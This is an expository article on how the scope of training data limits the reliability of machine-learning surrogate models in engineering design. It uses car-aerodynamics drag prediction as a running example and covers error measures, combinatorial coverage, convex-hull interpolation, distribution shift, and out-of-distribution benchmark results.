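# Training-data scope and the reliability of machine-learning tools in engineering design

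## Where machine-learning tools enter engineering design

Engineering design is the work of deciding a product's shape, dimensions and materials before anyone manufactures it. Engineers judge a design by its performance, such as the drag of a car body or the stress in a bracket. For decades they have calculated much of that performance with simulations, which are programs that solve the equations of physics for one particular design. With machine learning, developers instead fit a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to past examples. The fitted model then gives an answer for a new case, often in under a second, without solving the equations.

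Software built on such a model is a *design tool* if it predicts a design's performance, proposes designs or answers design questions. Because the model learns from examples, the tool's reliability depends on its *training-data scope*, meaning the designs, conditions and physical regimes that those examples represent.

### The stages of a project

Most projects pass through four stages. At the concept stage, designers generate many candidates, compare them and discard nearly all. In detailed analysis, engineers thoroughly simulate and refine the few that remain. They then build and test prototypes. At the approval stage, the company (and, for regulated products, a public authority) decides on the evidence whether the product may go on sale. The *front end* of a project is the part before detailed analysis, when changes are cheap and information is scarce.

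*HGPTrans* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in car aerodynamics from inside the Chinese carmaker BYD. A wind-tunnel test needs a physical prototype. An airflow simulation needs a cleaned-up digital model of the body and a mesh that divides the surrounding air into millions of small cells. Solving the equations on that mesh and processing the results takes hours to days for one car. Stylists produce dozens to hundreds of candidate shapes on a tight schedule, so the time each simulation takes limits how many of them anyone can examine.

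### Kinds of design tool

A *surrogate* is a trained model that stands in for a slow simulation or an experiment. Engineers train it on designs and operating conditions paired with the simulated or measured performance of each, and it then predicts the same quantity for a new design. *EngiBench* (Felten, Apaza and colleagues, 2025), a library of design problems for comparing such methods, describes a surrogate as a function from a design and its conditions to the objectives that the engineer cares about. The prediction may be one number, such as a drag coefficient, or a whole field of numbers. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared surrogates that predict the air pressure at points all over a car's surface. Most of the best-performing surrogates needed about 30 milliseconds per car.

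Generative or inverse models work in the opposite direction. They are also trained on existing designs with their properties and performance, but the engineer specifies the wanted properties and conditions, and the model returns a design. Felten and colleagues caution that this design is rarely optimal. Engineers often treat it as a first guess and improve it with a conventional optimiser. An article sponsored by the software company Ansys on the Japanese site Mynavi News describes a typical case. The engineer feeds the shapes of past exhaust manifolds to a tool called GeomAI, which generates new candidate shapes. A separate surrogate, SimAI, or an ordinary simulation then estimates how each would perform, because generating a shape does not establish its performance. Elrefaie and colleagues point out that when a surrogate evaluates the generated design, the design is only as reliable as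 that surrogate.

A language-model assistant, by contrast, is trained on very large collections of text and returns text or, when connected to other software, instructions for that software. Ansys offers a chat assistant that answers questions about using its products. SimScale, a simulation company, claims in its press release *From Engineering Intent to Validated Design in Minutes* that its assistants extract requirements from project documents, set up and run the simulations, and write the report. Engineers can usually find out which simulations were used to train their own company's surrogate, but developers don't disclose most of the text used to train language models.

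### Current use

Estimates of how widely engineers use these tools vary greatly between surveys. For *The State of Engineering AI 2026* (2026), SimScale commissioned a survey of 350 senior engineering leaders at companies with more than 1,000 employees. In it, 92% said their organisations had deployed surrogates in 2025, but 84% described the deployment as limited and only 8% as extensive. On AI in general, 80% were running pilots and 9% had a mature programme. Albright's *Engineering Technology Outlook 2026* (2025) reports much lower use among 194 readers of the trade magazine *Digital Engineering*. Of these readers, 33% already used AI or machine learning of any kind, and 12% used generative design software, down from 16% a year earlier. The two surveys asked different questions of different people. A head of engineering may accurately report a deployment that most of the department has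 never used, and SimScale has a product to sell. Neither survey gives a good estimate for engineers at large. Both are consistent with many firms having tried the tools and few depending on them, much as in 2023, when, according to McKinsey's *On the brink of a revolution?*, two-thirds of respondents had used such simulation tools and 5% used them at scale.

The market-research firm Cambashi, in its release *AI Is Transforming the CAE/Simulation Software Market* (2026), sees the clearest near-term commercial value in surrogates and similar models, and names the automotive and aerospace industries as the most active early adopters. Assistants are used for more routine work, such as documentation, error detection and searching for engineering knowledge, according to a survey by the vendor WSCAD summarised in instrumentation.co.za's *AI could help relieve pressure on electrical design engineers*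 (2026). Use also falls later in a project. Only 8% of SimScale's respondents reported no AI assistant or agent at the concept stage, against 50% at prototype and test; the question did not cover the approval stage. SimScale also claims that teams with AI-enabled workflows evaluate an average of 56 design variants per programme, against 17 for teams without them. The ratio is 3.3, but the company's accompanying press release, *Engineering AI Is Redefining Product Design as Teams Test Nearly 4x More* (2026), gives it as "nearly four times". If the claim is roughly right, engineers now have far more predictions to check.

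### How engineers state a tool's accuracy

Developers divide their examples before they train a model. They fit the model to the *training set* and keep back the *test set*, so that they can compare the model's predictions with known answers that were not used in training. *DrivAerNet++* (Elrefaie, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 8,000 simulated cars, has 5,600 cars for training, 1,200 for testing and 1,200 for checks during development. In a *random split*, developers assign examples to the sets at random. With 1,000 simulated cars, for example, they might train on a random 800 and test on the other 200. Any body style that is common among the 1,000 will then almost certainly appear in both sets, so the test score measures how well the model predicts results for new cars of familiar kinds.

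For drag, the tools predict the drag coefficient $C_D$, which is the drag force divided by $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho U^2 A$, where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $U$ the speed and $A$ the frontal area of the car. Dividing by these quantities lets engineers compare the shapes of cars of different sizes. The 400 BYD designs of Liu and colleagues have drag coefficients from 0.19 to 0.28. Four invented test cars show how the usual error measures work.

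| Car | $C_D$ from simulation | $C_D$ from surrogate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.240 | 0.245 | 2.1% |
| B | 0.250 | 0.245 | 2.0% |
| C | 0.260 | 0.265 | 1.9% |
| D | 0.270 | 0.265 | 1.9% |

The *relative error* is the size of the prediction error divided by the true value. For car B, it is 0.005 / 0.250, or 2%. The *mean percentage error* is the average of the relative errors over the test set, here also about 2%. Engineers normally ignore the sign of each error when averaging. If they kept it, the high and low predictions in the table would almost cancel, and the surrogate would look close to perfect.

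*R-squared* ($R^2$) compares the surrogate with a very lazy competitor, one that gives every car the average drag of the test set:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the surrogate}}{\text{sum of squared differences from the average}}$$

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. For the four cars, the sums are 0.0001 and 0.0005, so $R^2$ is 0.8. If the cars were much more alike, with true values of 0.250, 0.252, 0.254 and 0.256, and the surrogate still missed each by 0.005, the mean percentage error would remain about 2%. But $R^2$ would fall to −4, because guessing the average would be far more accurate.

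This matters in practice because candidates for the same car tend to be alike. In the table, the surrogate gives A and B the same drag, so an engineer cannot use it to choose between them. Liu and colleagues' results show the same effect on production cars. Their surrogate had a relative error of 1.56% on saloons and 2.12% on sport utility vehicles, yet $R^2$ was lower for the saloons (0.770 against 0.816), whose drag values were less widely spread. Liu and colleagues also report a measure closer to the purpose of screening. When any two saloons in the test set were compared, the surrogate correctly predicted which had the lower drag for 86.9% of the pairs. The test set was small, with only 30 cars (15% of 200 saloons).

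An $R^2$ also means little unless the reader knows which quantity it describes. The best models in *CarBench* reached 0.96 for surface pressure on 1,154 unseen cars, but *CarBench* did not evaluate drag.

### Verification and validation

Simulation standards distinguish verification from validation. *Verification* establishes that the computer has solved the chosen equations correctly. An engineer might refine the mesh, for instance, and see whether the answer changes. *Validation* establishes how well the result matches the physical world for the intended purpose, and it requires measurements. *DrivAerNet++* did both. For verification, it checked that each simulation had converged, meaning that its answer had settled. For validation, it based its cars on a reference body with published wind-tunnel data, so that simulation could be compared with experiment.

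Everyday usage of "validation" is looser than the standards' definition. *DrivAerNet++*, by Elrefaie and colleagues, also uses the word for the convergence check, and machine-learning developers call the examples they hold back for tuning a "validation set". SimScale advertises a "validated design", but the steps it lists, from preparing the geometry to the final report, include no physical measurement, so they are not validation in the standards' sense.

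*Verification of output* means checking a particular result of a tool against a *reference evaluation*, the trusted but resource-intensive check by which engineers judge the tool. Suppose that a surrogate gives a shape a drag coefficient of 0.231 and a full simulation gives 0.239. The surrogate's error relative to the simulation is 3.3%, but this comparison doesn't measure how far the simulation may differ from a wind-tunnel test. For drag estimates, Elrefaie and colleagues cite an average error below 0.005 against wind-tunnel measurements as acceptable, and the errors of both the surrogate and the simulation count towards that limit.

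### The running example

A carmaker wants a new saloon with low drag. The project is at the concept stage, and the stylists have produced 1,000 body shapes. The engineers will use a surrogate model to screen the shapes and pass a shortlist to detailed analysis. The surrogate was trained on simulations of notchbacks, which are saloons with a distinct step between the rear window and the boot lid. The reference evaluation is a full flow simulation with the same settings as the training simulations, so any difference between its drag figure and the surrogate's is the surrogate's error.

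*A Benchmarking Framework for AI models in Automotive Aerodynamics* (2025) describes DrivAerML, a public training dataset containing 500 variants of a single notchback car body, made by varying 16 geometric parameters. Each simulation in the dataset used a mesh of around 160 million cells, according to *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* (2026).

In the BYD study, Liu and colleagues' surrogate takes 0.293 seconds per car, including the time to load and simplify the mesh, so 1,000 shapes would take just under five minutes. They estimate that a full simulation of such a detailed body takes tens of hours. At 20 hours each, 1,000 simulations would take 20,000 hours, or more than two years if the carmaker ran them one after another. It could run many at once, but it would still have to pay for the same amount of computing. Even the coarser simulations in *DrivAerNet++*,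 with 24 million cells each, used about 3 million processor-hours in total, or at least 375 per car.

Liu and colleagues recommend using their surrogate to rank candidates early on and running high-fidelity evaluations before freezing a design. That is sensible, but it leaves most of the carmaker's problem open. The surrogate will return a drag coefficient for every one of the 1,000 shapes, in the same format and at the same speed, including any whose tail or wheels are unlike those in the training simulations. Before the carmaker discards any shape based on those numbers, it needs to know for which shapes it can trust the surrogate and how many it must check with a full simulation.

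## What the scope of training data means

Programmers write ordinary software to a specification, but nobody writes down which car bodies a drag surrogate should work for. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that machine-learning components "are specified by their training data", so an engineer who wants to know which designs a surrogate can handle has to start with the examples it was trained on.

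Each training example has a *label*, the performance figure that the model learns to predict. A new design is in scope if the training set contains enough examples that are close to it in all the variables that affect performance at once, and if their labels come from the kind of evaluation that the surrogate is meant to replace. Applying this test requires numbers for "enough" and "close". In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) call a point covered when at least a chosen number of examples lie within a chosen distance of it. They leave both numbers to people who know the application, so two engineers can reasonably set different limits on the scope of the same training set.

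### Scope, size, quality and accuracy

Adding 5,000 more variants of the same notchback to DrivAerML would make the dataset eleven times as large, but it would still contain no estate cars. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues describe a case in which the larger of two sets of satellite images was worse for training a model to recognise aircraft. A model trained on the larger set, of 21,151 images, lost accuracy when tested on the smaller set, of 10,849, while a model trained on the smaller set lost none when tested on the larger. They attribute the difference to combinations of image attributes that the larger set lacked.

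More data of the same kind can even increase a model's error on cases unlike its training data. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, trained models to predict the formation energy of crystals, a measure of their stability. They excluded every compound containing hydrogen from training, then tested the models on those compounds. When they enlarged the training set from 10,000 to a million crystals, the average error on the hydrogen compounds rose fivefold. A larger model does not make up for narrow training data either. *AeroZoo* (2026) compared two surrogates on 400 DrivAerML cars, one with 20 million adjustable parameters and one with 354 million, and their errors in surface pressure differed by less than 3%.

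Label quality, meaning how close the labels are to the truth, is separate from scope. DrivAerML's simulations use very fine meshes, so its labels are probably good, but they all describe one body style. Average accuracy on a test set drawn from the same examples doesn't measure scope either, because the test set has the same gaps. Wide scope also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The *AeroZoo* dataset covers seven families of shapes, including cars, aircraft and machine parts, at sizes from 2 cm to 20 m. Even on test cases like those in training, current surrogates had errors several times the solver's mesh sensitivity, which is how much its answer changes with the mesh.

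### The components of scope

The simplest component of scope is the *range* of each variable. If the rear windows in the training set slope at 20° to 35° from the horizontal, a window at 40° is out of range, and a program can flag it by comparing its angle with those two limits. But a design can be within range on every variable and still be unlike anything in the training set.

Suppose the carmaker trained its surrogate on 500 notchbacks of similar overall length. A shallow rear window takes up more of the length behind the doors and usually leaves room for only a short boot lid. The invented counts below illustrate this.

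| Rear window | Boot lid 300–400 mm | Boot lid 400–500 mm | Boot lid 500–600 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25° | 120 | 40 | 0 |
| 25–30° | 45 | 130 | 35 |
| 30–35° | 0 | 30 | 100 |

A stylist now draws a car with a rear window at 22° and a boot lid of 580 mm. The training set has 160 cars with windows that shallow and 135 with boot lids that long, but none with both. Air leaving this window flows over a longer boot lid than in any simulation with a window this shallow, and the surrogate was trained on no example of how that affects drag.

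Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, turn such tables into a measure borrowed from software testing. They divide each variable into bands and list the combinations of $t$ values that occur. For a dataset $D$, *combinatorial coverage* is

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

where $|D^t|$ is the number of combinations that occur in the data and $|U^t|$ the number that are possible. In the table, seven of the nine pairs occur, so coverage is 78%. A companion measure compares the new designs $T$ with the training set $S$:

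$$SDCC^t(T,S) = \frac{|T^t \setminus S^t|}{|T^t|}$$

This measure is the share of combinations in the new designs that do not appear in the training data. If the stylists' shapes fall into four cells of the table and one of these is the empty cell at the top right, the value is 25%.

Counting pairs keeps the task manageable. Dividing each of DrivAerML's 16 geometric parameters into three bands gives about 43 million complete combinations, of which 500 cars can cover at most 500. But there are only 1,080 pairs of values, and each car covers 120. How useful the measure is depends on which variables are chosen. Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. At 30°, it recognised 76% of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training and 51% of the rest. At 60°, it recognised only 31% even of the fully covered images. When the researchers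 dropped the one variable that depended on rotation, the link between coverage and error disappeared.

This kind of coverage does not distinguish a cell with 30 cars from one with 130, so *density* needs separate attention. *Quantitative interpretation explains machine learning models for chemical reaction prediction* reports an extreme case from an experiment on reactions that can yield either of two arrangements of the same atoms. When only about 1% of the training examples had one of the arrangements, the model never learned to predict it, although it predicted both when the examples were balanced. However, Asudeh and colleagues note that a model may still do well in a sparse region if the behaviour there resembles that of better-covered regions.

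The *physical regime* can change while the shape stays the same. For flows, engineers usually describe it by the Reynolds number,

$$Re = \frac{\rho U L}{\mu}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $U$ the speed, $L$ the length of the body and $\mu$ the viscosity of the air. A car 4.5 m long at 30 m/s has a Reynolds number of about 9 million; a one-fifth scale model at the same speed has 1.8 million, and the air may separate from its surface at a different place. DrivAerML has a single Reynolds number, so it contains no information about how drag changes with speed.

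How far an input lies outside the trained range is a poor guide to how much the flow changes. *ChannelFlow-Tools* (2025) describes surrogates for flow past obstacles in a channel, trained at Reynolds numbers from 3,000 to 8,000. They did worse at 2,000 and below than at 9,000 and above, because the flow structures differ more on the low side. In *DD-RNO* (2026), by contrast, a surrogate for aerofoils (wing sections) still predicted the air's velocity with an average error of about 4% at half the lowest Reynolds number in its training set. However, the test used one symmetrical aerofoil pointing straight into the wind, which is an easy case. A flow regime can also be missing from the training data even when every input is within the trained range. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (2025) points out that some combinations of curvature and thickness within a standard family of aerofoils may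 produce such flows.

Labels also come from a particular source, either a simulation with its own solver, mesh and modelling assumptions or a laboratory. If a carmaker mixed simulated and wind-tunnel drag figures, and the tunnel read 0.005 higher, the model would learn that difference as an effect of the shapes the engineers happened to test in the tunnel. In a study of devices that form droplets in fine channels, *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) accordingly treats changes of publication, device and fluid as separate threats to a surrogate.

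Some variables that affect performance are missing from the training data. For example, simulations normally use a car's nominal shape, but manufacturing tolerances make the panel gaps on a real car slightly wider or narrower. Comparing the recorded variables cannot reveal this difference between the production car and the training examples, so someone who knows how factories build the cars has to point it out.

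### The convex hull and the interpolation dispute

Engineers have long had a rule of thumb that interpolation is safe and extrapolation is not. The usual definition is that a model interpolates when its input lies inside the *convex hull* of the training points and extrapolates when it lies outside. The hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. With one variable it is the range, and with two it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Equivalently, it is the set of all weighted averages of the points. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the use of the hull as a limit for neural networks to a 1994 paper by Courrieu.

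The stylist's car lies outside the hull. For every car in the occupied cells of the table, the boot-lid length in millimetres minus 20 times the window angle in degrees is at most 100, so the same limit applies to any weighted average of those cars. For the stylist's car, the figure is 580 − (20 × 22) = 140, which is above the limit.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 variables, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. They draw on a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. If the number of examples stays below $2^{d/2}/d$, the chance that a new point lies inside their hull approaches zero as $d$ grows. For 100 dimensions, this limit is about 11 trillion examples.

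*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface. If a point in a box counts as "near the edge" when any of its variables is in the top or bottom 5% of its range, then 19% of the box is near the edge with two variables, 81% with 16, and more than 99.99% with 100. A new design with many variables is therefore almost certain to be more extreme than the training examples in some direction, even if the same process produced them all.

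Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and examined random selections of the 512 numbers with which it represents each picture. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures, but this fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Such networks still classify new pictures well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the networks extrapolate nearly all the time and that being inside the hull does not indicate accuracy.

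Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes which space to apply it in. If training points lie along a bent wire, a new point halfway along the wire is between its neighbours but outside their hull in the surrounding space. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in the last layer of several image classifiers to between four and eight, with no loss of accuracy, and almost all the test images then lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers, only about half did, which allowed a direct comparison of the images inside with those outside. Distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly, and being inside the hull added little reliable information.

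That comparison is the better evidence on the practical question, because Balestriero and colleagues inferred from good overall performance that the hull is irrelevant, without comparing errors inside and outside it. Both papers used images, however, and a surrogate model that predicts drag may behave differently.

For the carmaker, the dispute is partly about what "interpolation" means. If only half the test images fall inside the hull of tens of thousands of images described by 16 numbers each, then most new variants of the DrivAerML notchback probably lie outside the hull of the 500 existing ones. *AeroZoo* still describes a test on another variant of the same family as interpolation, because the new car closely resembles the old ones. The rule of thumb is useful in this looser sense, but the hull is a poor way to apply it. If the carmaker had trained only on the 120 cars at the top left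 of the table and the 100 at the bottom right, a car in the middle cell would lie inside or very near the hull but far from every example. A car just outside the hull, meanwhile, may differ from a training car by a few millimetres.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses *hyperpolation* for a departure from the training examples in a direction in which they do not vary. Changing the Reynolds number is such a departure for a surrogate trained on DrivAerML, because the examples contain no Reynolds-number trend to extend.

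### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

Standard learning theory, as the National Academies point out, assumes that training and use draw on one unchanging distribution of cases. Distribution shift is any departure from this, and it has two forms. Write $x$ for the recorded inputs and $y$ for the label. The probability of meeting a given pair is

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

so either the mix of inputs, $p(x)$, can change or the relation between input and output, $p(y \mid x)$. Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone *covariate shift*. *Combatting over-specialization bias in growing chemical databases* similarly separates a shift in the data from a shift in the learning task.

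The carmaker faces covariate shift if its stylists switch from notchbacks to fastbacks, whose rooflines slope to the tail without a step. The old simulations remain correct because the solver would still give each old shape the same drag, and engineers can fill the gap in the training data by simulating some fastbacks. They can also detect the shift from the shapes alone, before running any simulations.

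A change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs does not show up in the inputs. *Multiscale Hypersonic Boundary Layer Reconstruction via Spectral Binning and Subdomain-wise Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes a model of the thin layer of air next to a surface at several times the speed of sound. The model took the Mach number, the speed relative to that of sound, as input, but not the Reynolds number. In one test, the Mach number matched the training data but the Reynolds number was far outside them, so the same input had a different correct answer. The model kept predicting flows typical of its training data, and its error bars were too narrow to include the true values across most of the flow. If the developers had recorded the Reynolds number as an input, a range check would have caught the change.

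### Whether a prediction out of scope has any support

The argument against using a surrogate model outside the scope of its training data is that the data constrain the model only in the region they cover. Its prediction for a new design outside that region is therefore unsupported.

The opening premise is better stated as "data constrain a model as far as its assumptions hold." Examples alone fix the answer only at the examples, because infinitely many functions pass through any 500 points. Taken literally, the original premise would therefore leave even a prediction for a car halfway between two near-identical ones without support. Such a prediction depends on an assumption, usually that drag changes smoothly with shape. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* makes this point for both interpolation and extrapolation.

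Whether a design lies outside the training data depends on how developers describe it to the model. Li and colleagues ran more than 700 tests in which they excluded a whole group of materials from training, such as everything containing one element. In one large database, their best model reached an $R^2$ above 0.95 on 85% of the elements left out. Most models in the study described an atom by properties such as its position in the periodic table, so a missing element still resembled some elements in the training data. If developers represent each element by a separate on-off switch, a model cannot in principle generalise to a new one. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish data that are new by label from data that are new in the model's representation. When they left out magnesium, 76% of its compounds lay in regions that the training data covered well. When they left out oxygen, 87% of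 its compounds lay outside those regions, with an $R^2$ near zero.

Developers can also build in knowledge that no example contains, most clearly by using dimensionless variables. A half-size model at twice the speed has the same Reynolds number as the full-size car and, at ordinary road speeds, the same drag coefficient. A surrogate that takes the Reynolds number as an input and predicts $C_D$ can therefore apply one simulation to all sizes and speeds with the same Reynolds number. This works only if the inputs include every relevant variable, and near the speed of sound the Mach number matters too. Symmetry helps less. A car and its mirror image have the same drag in a headwind, but knowing this doesn't help predict the effect of a new kind of tail.

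A conservation law can be exactly right and still leave the answer wrong. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* combines a learned model of droplet diameter with conservation of volume. If fluid flows in at a rate $Q$ and leaves as droplets of diameter $d$, the number of droplets per second is

$$f = \frac{6Q}{\pi d^3}$$

for any fluid and any device. But the diameter still comes from the data. If the model predicts it 10% too large for an unfamiliar fluid, the formula gives a frequency 25% too low. Developers can go further and have a solver work out the equations for the new shape, as in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026), which joins a surrogate to a flow solver. The physics then supports the answer directly, but the engineer has to pay for a solver run.

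Building a physical law into a model therefore widens its scope if the law still holds in the new regime, involves the variable that changed, and determines the quantity the engineer wants. For the shallow window with the long boot lid, neither symmetry nor the Reynolds number determines where the air leaves the surface, so the surrogate's prediction depends on its training examples. The prediction may be right, but the engineer has no good reason to rely on it before running a full simulation.

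### Measured gaps in molecular datasets

In *Coverage bias in small molecule machine learning*, Kretschmer, Seipp and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the intended range of molecules training sets cover. They examined ten datasets that developers often use to train models of properties such as toxicity and solubility. To represent all small molecules of biological interest, they merged 14 databases into a list of 718,097 structures and took a random sample of 20,000. They measured the distance between two molecules by the number of bonds that must be removed before the remainders match, and drew a map that places similar molecules close together.

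Most of the datasets covered the map very unevenly and left large regions empty. A major reason is that laboratories measure compounds they can buy or make cheaply, whether or not they are useful for training a model. The usual tests do not reveal the gaps, because a class of compounds that is missing from the dataset is also missing from its test set. Chemists often use a stricter split, which puts all molecules with the same core structure in either the training set or the test set. Even with this split, Kretschmer and colleagues found that almost every test molecule was fairly similar to one in the training set.

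The method can show that a dataset has gaps but cannot prove that it has none, because a flat map distorts distances, the merged list is incomplete, and the choice of reference set is partly subjective. Kretschmer and colleagues add that datasets built from quantum-chemical calculations usually avoid such gaps, since a molecule doesn't have to be for sale to be simulated. Datasets of simulated cars have the same advantage when developers vary the shape systematically. A carmaker's archive of past projects lacks this advantage because it contains only the shapes that earlier teams thought worth simulating.

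## How accuracy changes outside the training data

Gaps in the training data do little harm if a surrogate stays accurate on the cases they leave out. Researchers test this by training a surrogate on one kind of case, evaluating it on another, and comparing the error with that on an ordinary test set. The results range from almost no loss of accuracy to predictions worse than always predicting a constant value, depending on how the two kinds of case differ.

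### A laser surrogate beyond its trained range

The simplest way to test accuracy outside the training data is to move one variable beyond its training range. In *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design*, Verrinder and Markham (2026) built a surrogate that predicts six measures of a semiconductor laser's performance from 12 properties of its stack of thin layers, such as the thickness and composition of certain layers. They simulated 4,999 designs spread evenly over chosen ranges and trained the surrogate on 3,499 of them. On 750 held-out test designs, $R^2$ was above 0.91 for all six measures, and the mean percentage errors were between 0.2% and 1.9%.

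One of the 12 properties is the total thickness of the waveguide, the layers that help confine the light, which ranged from 20 to 500 nanometres in the training data. Verrinder and Markham took a design with an 80-nanometre waveguide, increased the thickness to 1,000 nanometres with everything else fixed, and compared the surrogate's predictions with the simulation's results as the thickness increased. The two began to diverge beyond 500 nanometres. For internal loss, the light absorbed inside the laser, the surrogate's predictions immediately trended in the wrong direction above that limit.

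This can happen because no training example constrains the network's prediction at, say, 700 nanometres. Each unit of this network applies a function that is almost a straight line for large inputs, so the network's predictions tend to follow a straight line far from the data, with a slope that depends on the fit inside the training range. If the true curve turns, the prediction continues in the same direction. For a designer, an error in direction is worse than an error in amount because it can lead them to make the opposite of the change they need.

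More data from the same ranges would probably not have helped. When Verrinder and Markham halved the training set, the average $R^2$ fell only from 0.94 to 0.91, so the full set already had enough examples for reasonable accuracy within those ranges. They swept only one variable from one starting design, and they expect the rate of divergence to depend on which variable leaves its range. The experiment shows that a surrogate with a good test score can fail just outside its training ranges, but it does not measure how often this happens.

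### Unfamiliar body styles

A change of body style alters many dimensions of a car at once. For surrogates that predict the pressure over a whole surface, researchers usually state the error as

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (\hat p_i - p_i)^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

where $p_i$ is the simulated pressure at point $i$, measured relative to the surrounding air, and $\hat p_i$ is the predicted pressure. A perfect prediction scores 0. A program that returned zero pressure everywhere, for any car, would score exactly 1. Because the sums run over the whole surface, an error of 0.15 does not mean that the drag is wrong by 15%.

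On their ordinary test set, in which all three body styles of *DrivAerNet++* also appeared in training, Elrefaie and colleagues found errors from 0.136 for the best of 11 surrogates to 0.380 for the worst. They then retrained two of the better ones, Transolver and Transolver++, with whole body styles left out. On the ordinary test set these two had errors of 0.150 and 0.157. (An estateback is an estate car, with a roof that runs to the tail.)

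| Trained on | Training cars | Tested on | Transolver | Transolver++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estatebacks and fastbacks | 5,374 | Notchbacks | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Fastbacks and notchbacks | 5,388 | Estatebacks | 0.239 | 0.218 |
| Fastbacks | 4,265 | Estatebacks and notchbacks | 0.254 | 0.245 |
| Estatebacks | 1,108 | Fastbacks and notchbacks | 0.398 | 0.419 |
| Notchbacks | 1,122 | Estatebacks and fastbacks | 0.430 | 0.448 |
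| Estatebacks and notchbacks | 2,231 | Fastbacks | 0.489 | 0.499 |

Transolver's error was only 15% above its ordinary level on notchbacks it had never seen, but more than three times that level on unseen fastbacks. The carmaker in the running example has trained its model only on notchbacks, and the table row for that case shows an error nearly three times the ordinary one. If any of the 1,000 shapes are fastbacks, the predictions for them deserve much less trust than the test score suggests.

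Elrefaie and colleagues caution against concluding that fastbacks are especially hard to predict or make especially good training data. The training sets with fastbacks are also the largest, and no two rows of the table share a test set, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of cars from the effect of their variety. As a control, they propose training one surrogate on fastbacks and another on the same number of estatebacks and notchbacks, then testing both on the same unseen notchbacks. Until someone runs that test, part of the extra error in the lower rows may come from training on fewer cars.

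The experiment isolates the effect of car shape from differences in physics or simulation method, because every car was simulated with the same solver under the same flow conditions.

### Cars from another simulation campaign

Engineers often want to apply a surrogate to cars that someone else simulated, or to reuse a published surrogate on their own cars. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) at Siemens and Stanford University took five surrogates trained on 436 notchbacks from DrivAerML and tested them, without further training, on four other datasets. DrivAerNet++ contains notchbacks and two other body styles. SHIFT-SUV contains quarter-scale sport utility vehicles. AhmedML and WindsorML contain simplified car-like blocks used to study airflow.

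The table gives the pressure errors, averaged over ten cars per new dataset (35 for WindsorML). The DrivAerML column covers 48 cars kept out of training. The last row is a baseline that assigns each car's true average pressure to every point on its surface.

| Surrogate | DrivAerML | DrivAerNet++ | SHIFT-SUV | AhmedML | WindsorML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoTransolver | 0.037 | 1.271 | 0.845 | 0.988 | 0.744 |
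| Transolver | 0.042 | 1.020 | 0.733 | 1.041 | 0.794 |
| DoMINO | 0.186 | 0.794 | 0.687 | 1.242 | 1.519 |
| GINO | 0.268 | 0.865 | 0.582 | 1.043 | 0.790 |
| X-MeshGraphNet | 0.278 | 1.194 | 1.110 | 2.036 | 0.900 |
| Average pressure everywhere | – | 0.771 | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.694 |

The error was above 1 in nine of the 20 combinations, so predicting zero everywhere would have been more accurate in those cases. The surrogate did worse than the average-pressure yardstick in 16. That yardstick has an unfair advantage because it uses the true average pressure of the car being predicted, but it contains no information about where on the body pressure is high or low.

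The five surrogates' accuracy on cars like those in the training data did not predict their accuracy on unfamiliar cars. GeoTransolver had the lowest error on DrivAerML but the highest on DrivAerNet++, where its error was 34 times as large. DoMINO had five times GeoTransolver's error on DrivAerML but the lowest error of the five on DrivAerNet++. An engineer who used the published test scores to choose a surrogate for the DrivAerNet++ cars would have picked the least accurate one.

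Nerrise and colleagues calculated drag by adding up the predicted pressure and friction over the surface. GeoTransolver's average drag error was 0.8% on DrivAerML, 50% on DrivAerNet++ and 199% on SHIFT-SUV.

### Separating shape from physics

These numbers reflect several causes at once. DrivAerML's simulations follow the unsteady flow at 38.9 metres per second and average it over time, whereas DrivAerNet++ uses steady simulations at 30 metres per second on much coarser meshes. Their turbulence models, which approximate the effect of eddies too small for the mesh, differ too. SHIFT-SUV and the simplified bodies also differ in physical scale. Nerrise and colleagues kept WindsorML's published coordinate axes, in which a different axis points upwards, so some of the error on that dataset may come from the axis convention rather than the aerodynamics.

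They derive an upper limit on how much the error can change between datasets, and it keeps the two kinds of cause apart. In slightly simplified notation,

$$|R_T - R_S| \le L\,W + \delta$$

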